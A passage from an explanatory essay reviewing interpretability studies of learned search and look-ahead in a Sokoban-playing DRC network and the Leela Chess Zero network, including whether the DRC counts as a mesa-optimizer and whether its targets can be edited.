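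But a calculation made of local steps can still be a search. A\* also works in small steps, none of which involves looking at the whole maze. Unlike a greedy agent, the DRC represents later pushes before it makes the first, and its choice of first push depends on whether the later ones lead anywhere.

That reply would also cover a spreading wave, whose value at each square depends on the whole route from there. But the DRC backtracks, and a wave doesn't. A wave spreads in every direction at once, and the distances it has already assigned are still correct when part of it reaches a dead end. Before moving the box, the DRC proposes a partial route along one branch of a junction, tests it against the walls and rejects it if it fails, then tries the other branch. When routes compete, the network holds two candidates at once and keeps only one. This behaviour is close to NicholasKees and janus's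 description of familiar search algorithms.

The evidence for backtracking is narrower than the evidence for the routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension kernels and competition in four more separately trained networks, but they demonstrated backtracking in detail in only one network. They also can't explain everything that network does. It sometimes leaves one box partway to push another, and a small change that shouldn't matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can change its plan.

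Whether this counts as search still depends partly on the definition. The DRC searches if search means proposing routes, testing them and dropping the failures before acting. But it mostly checks whether a route connects, so it arguably falls short of a definition that requires scoring each route by its outcome. Oliver Sourbut's narrower definition fits the DRC better than it fits a wave, because the DRC has proposals to weigh.

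Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses that term for a trained system that is itself an optimiser, and its definition requires an explicit representation of the objective. The closest thing Taufeeque and colleagues identify is the positive activation that starts at the targets, which leaves out the penalty for each step. This could be called a simplified objective or just a feature of how routes form, and it isn't clear that further experiments on the route-building mechanism would settle which.

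### Look-ahead in a chess network

There is also evidence of lookahead in a network trained on chess, a much harder game. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version couldn't. In each puzzle, they looked at the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up (the third move).

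The network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would end reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Other squares had much smaller effects. They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero reduced the odds enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

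These results show that a move the player hasn't yet reached affects the current choice, but they concern a single line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for comparison between lines, using 609 puzzles in which the network strongly favoured neither of two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. This is much closer to comparing routes, because a later part of one candidate affects the choice between both. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. He says he can't definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and he found that the network handles different patterns of captures and checkmates differently.

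Even a network that finds the right move by looking ahead may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations at each layer of the same chess network into move probabilities. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. On these puzzles, the network still showed the signs of lookahead that Jenner and colleagues had reported. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

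The correct moves were often sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quieter ones. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to favor safe play. When they edited the activations to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On another set, the same edit let the network solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit does more than recover lost solutions. It may make the network play more aggressively in general, which helps in puzzles that reward aggression.

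An agent that takes the bait in a trap may therefore have found the right route but followed a stronger habit instead. This is another reason failure is weaker evidence against search than success is for it.

### Routes, not goals

The edits to the Sokoban networks changed the route the agent or a box took, or which move came next, but left the targets in place. In *Searching for Goals*, Bush describes retargeting as infeasible in this environment but doesn't explain why. One likely obstacle is that Sokoban has only one kind of goal, getting every box onto a target, so training gives the network no practice in switching between goals.

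The clearest evidence of search and the clearest goal edits come from different networks. The DRC backtracks, but these studies don't show it pursuing an injected target. The maze network follows injected targets, but researchers haven't traced how it turns a marked location into a route.

Researchers might be able to combine the two by giving a DRC a false target. Of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled, eight mostly mark where the targets are, and chains grow backward from the targets. If an edit started a chain at an ordinary square behind an obstacle, researchers could watch the path channels to see whether the network tried a route, withdrew it and built another before pushing the box. But a single edit might not be enough. The network also activates path channels directly from the picture of the board, so the real targets would keep starting their own chains.
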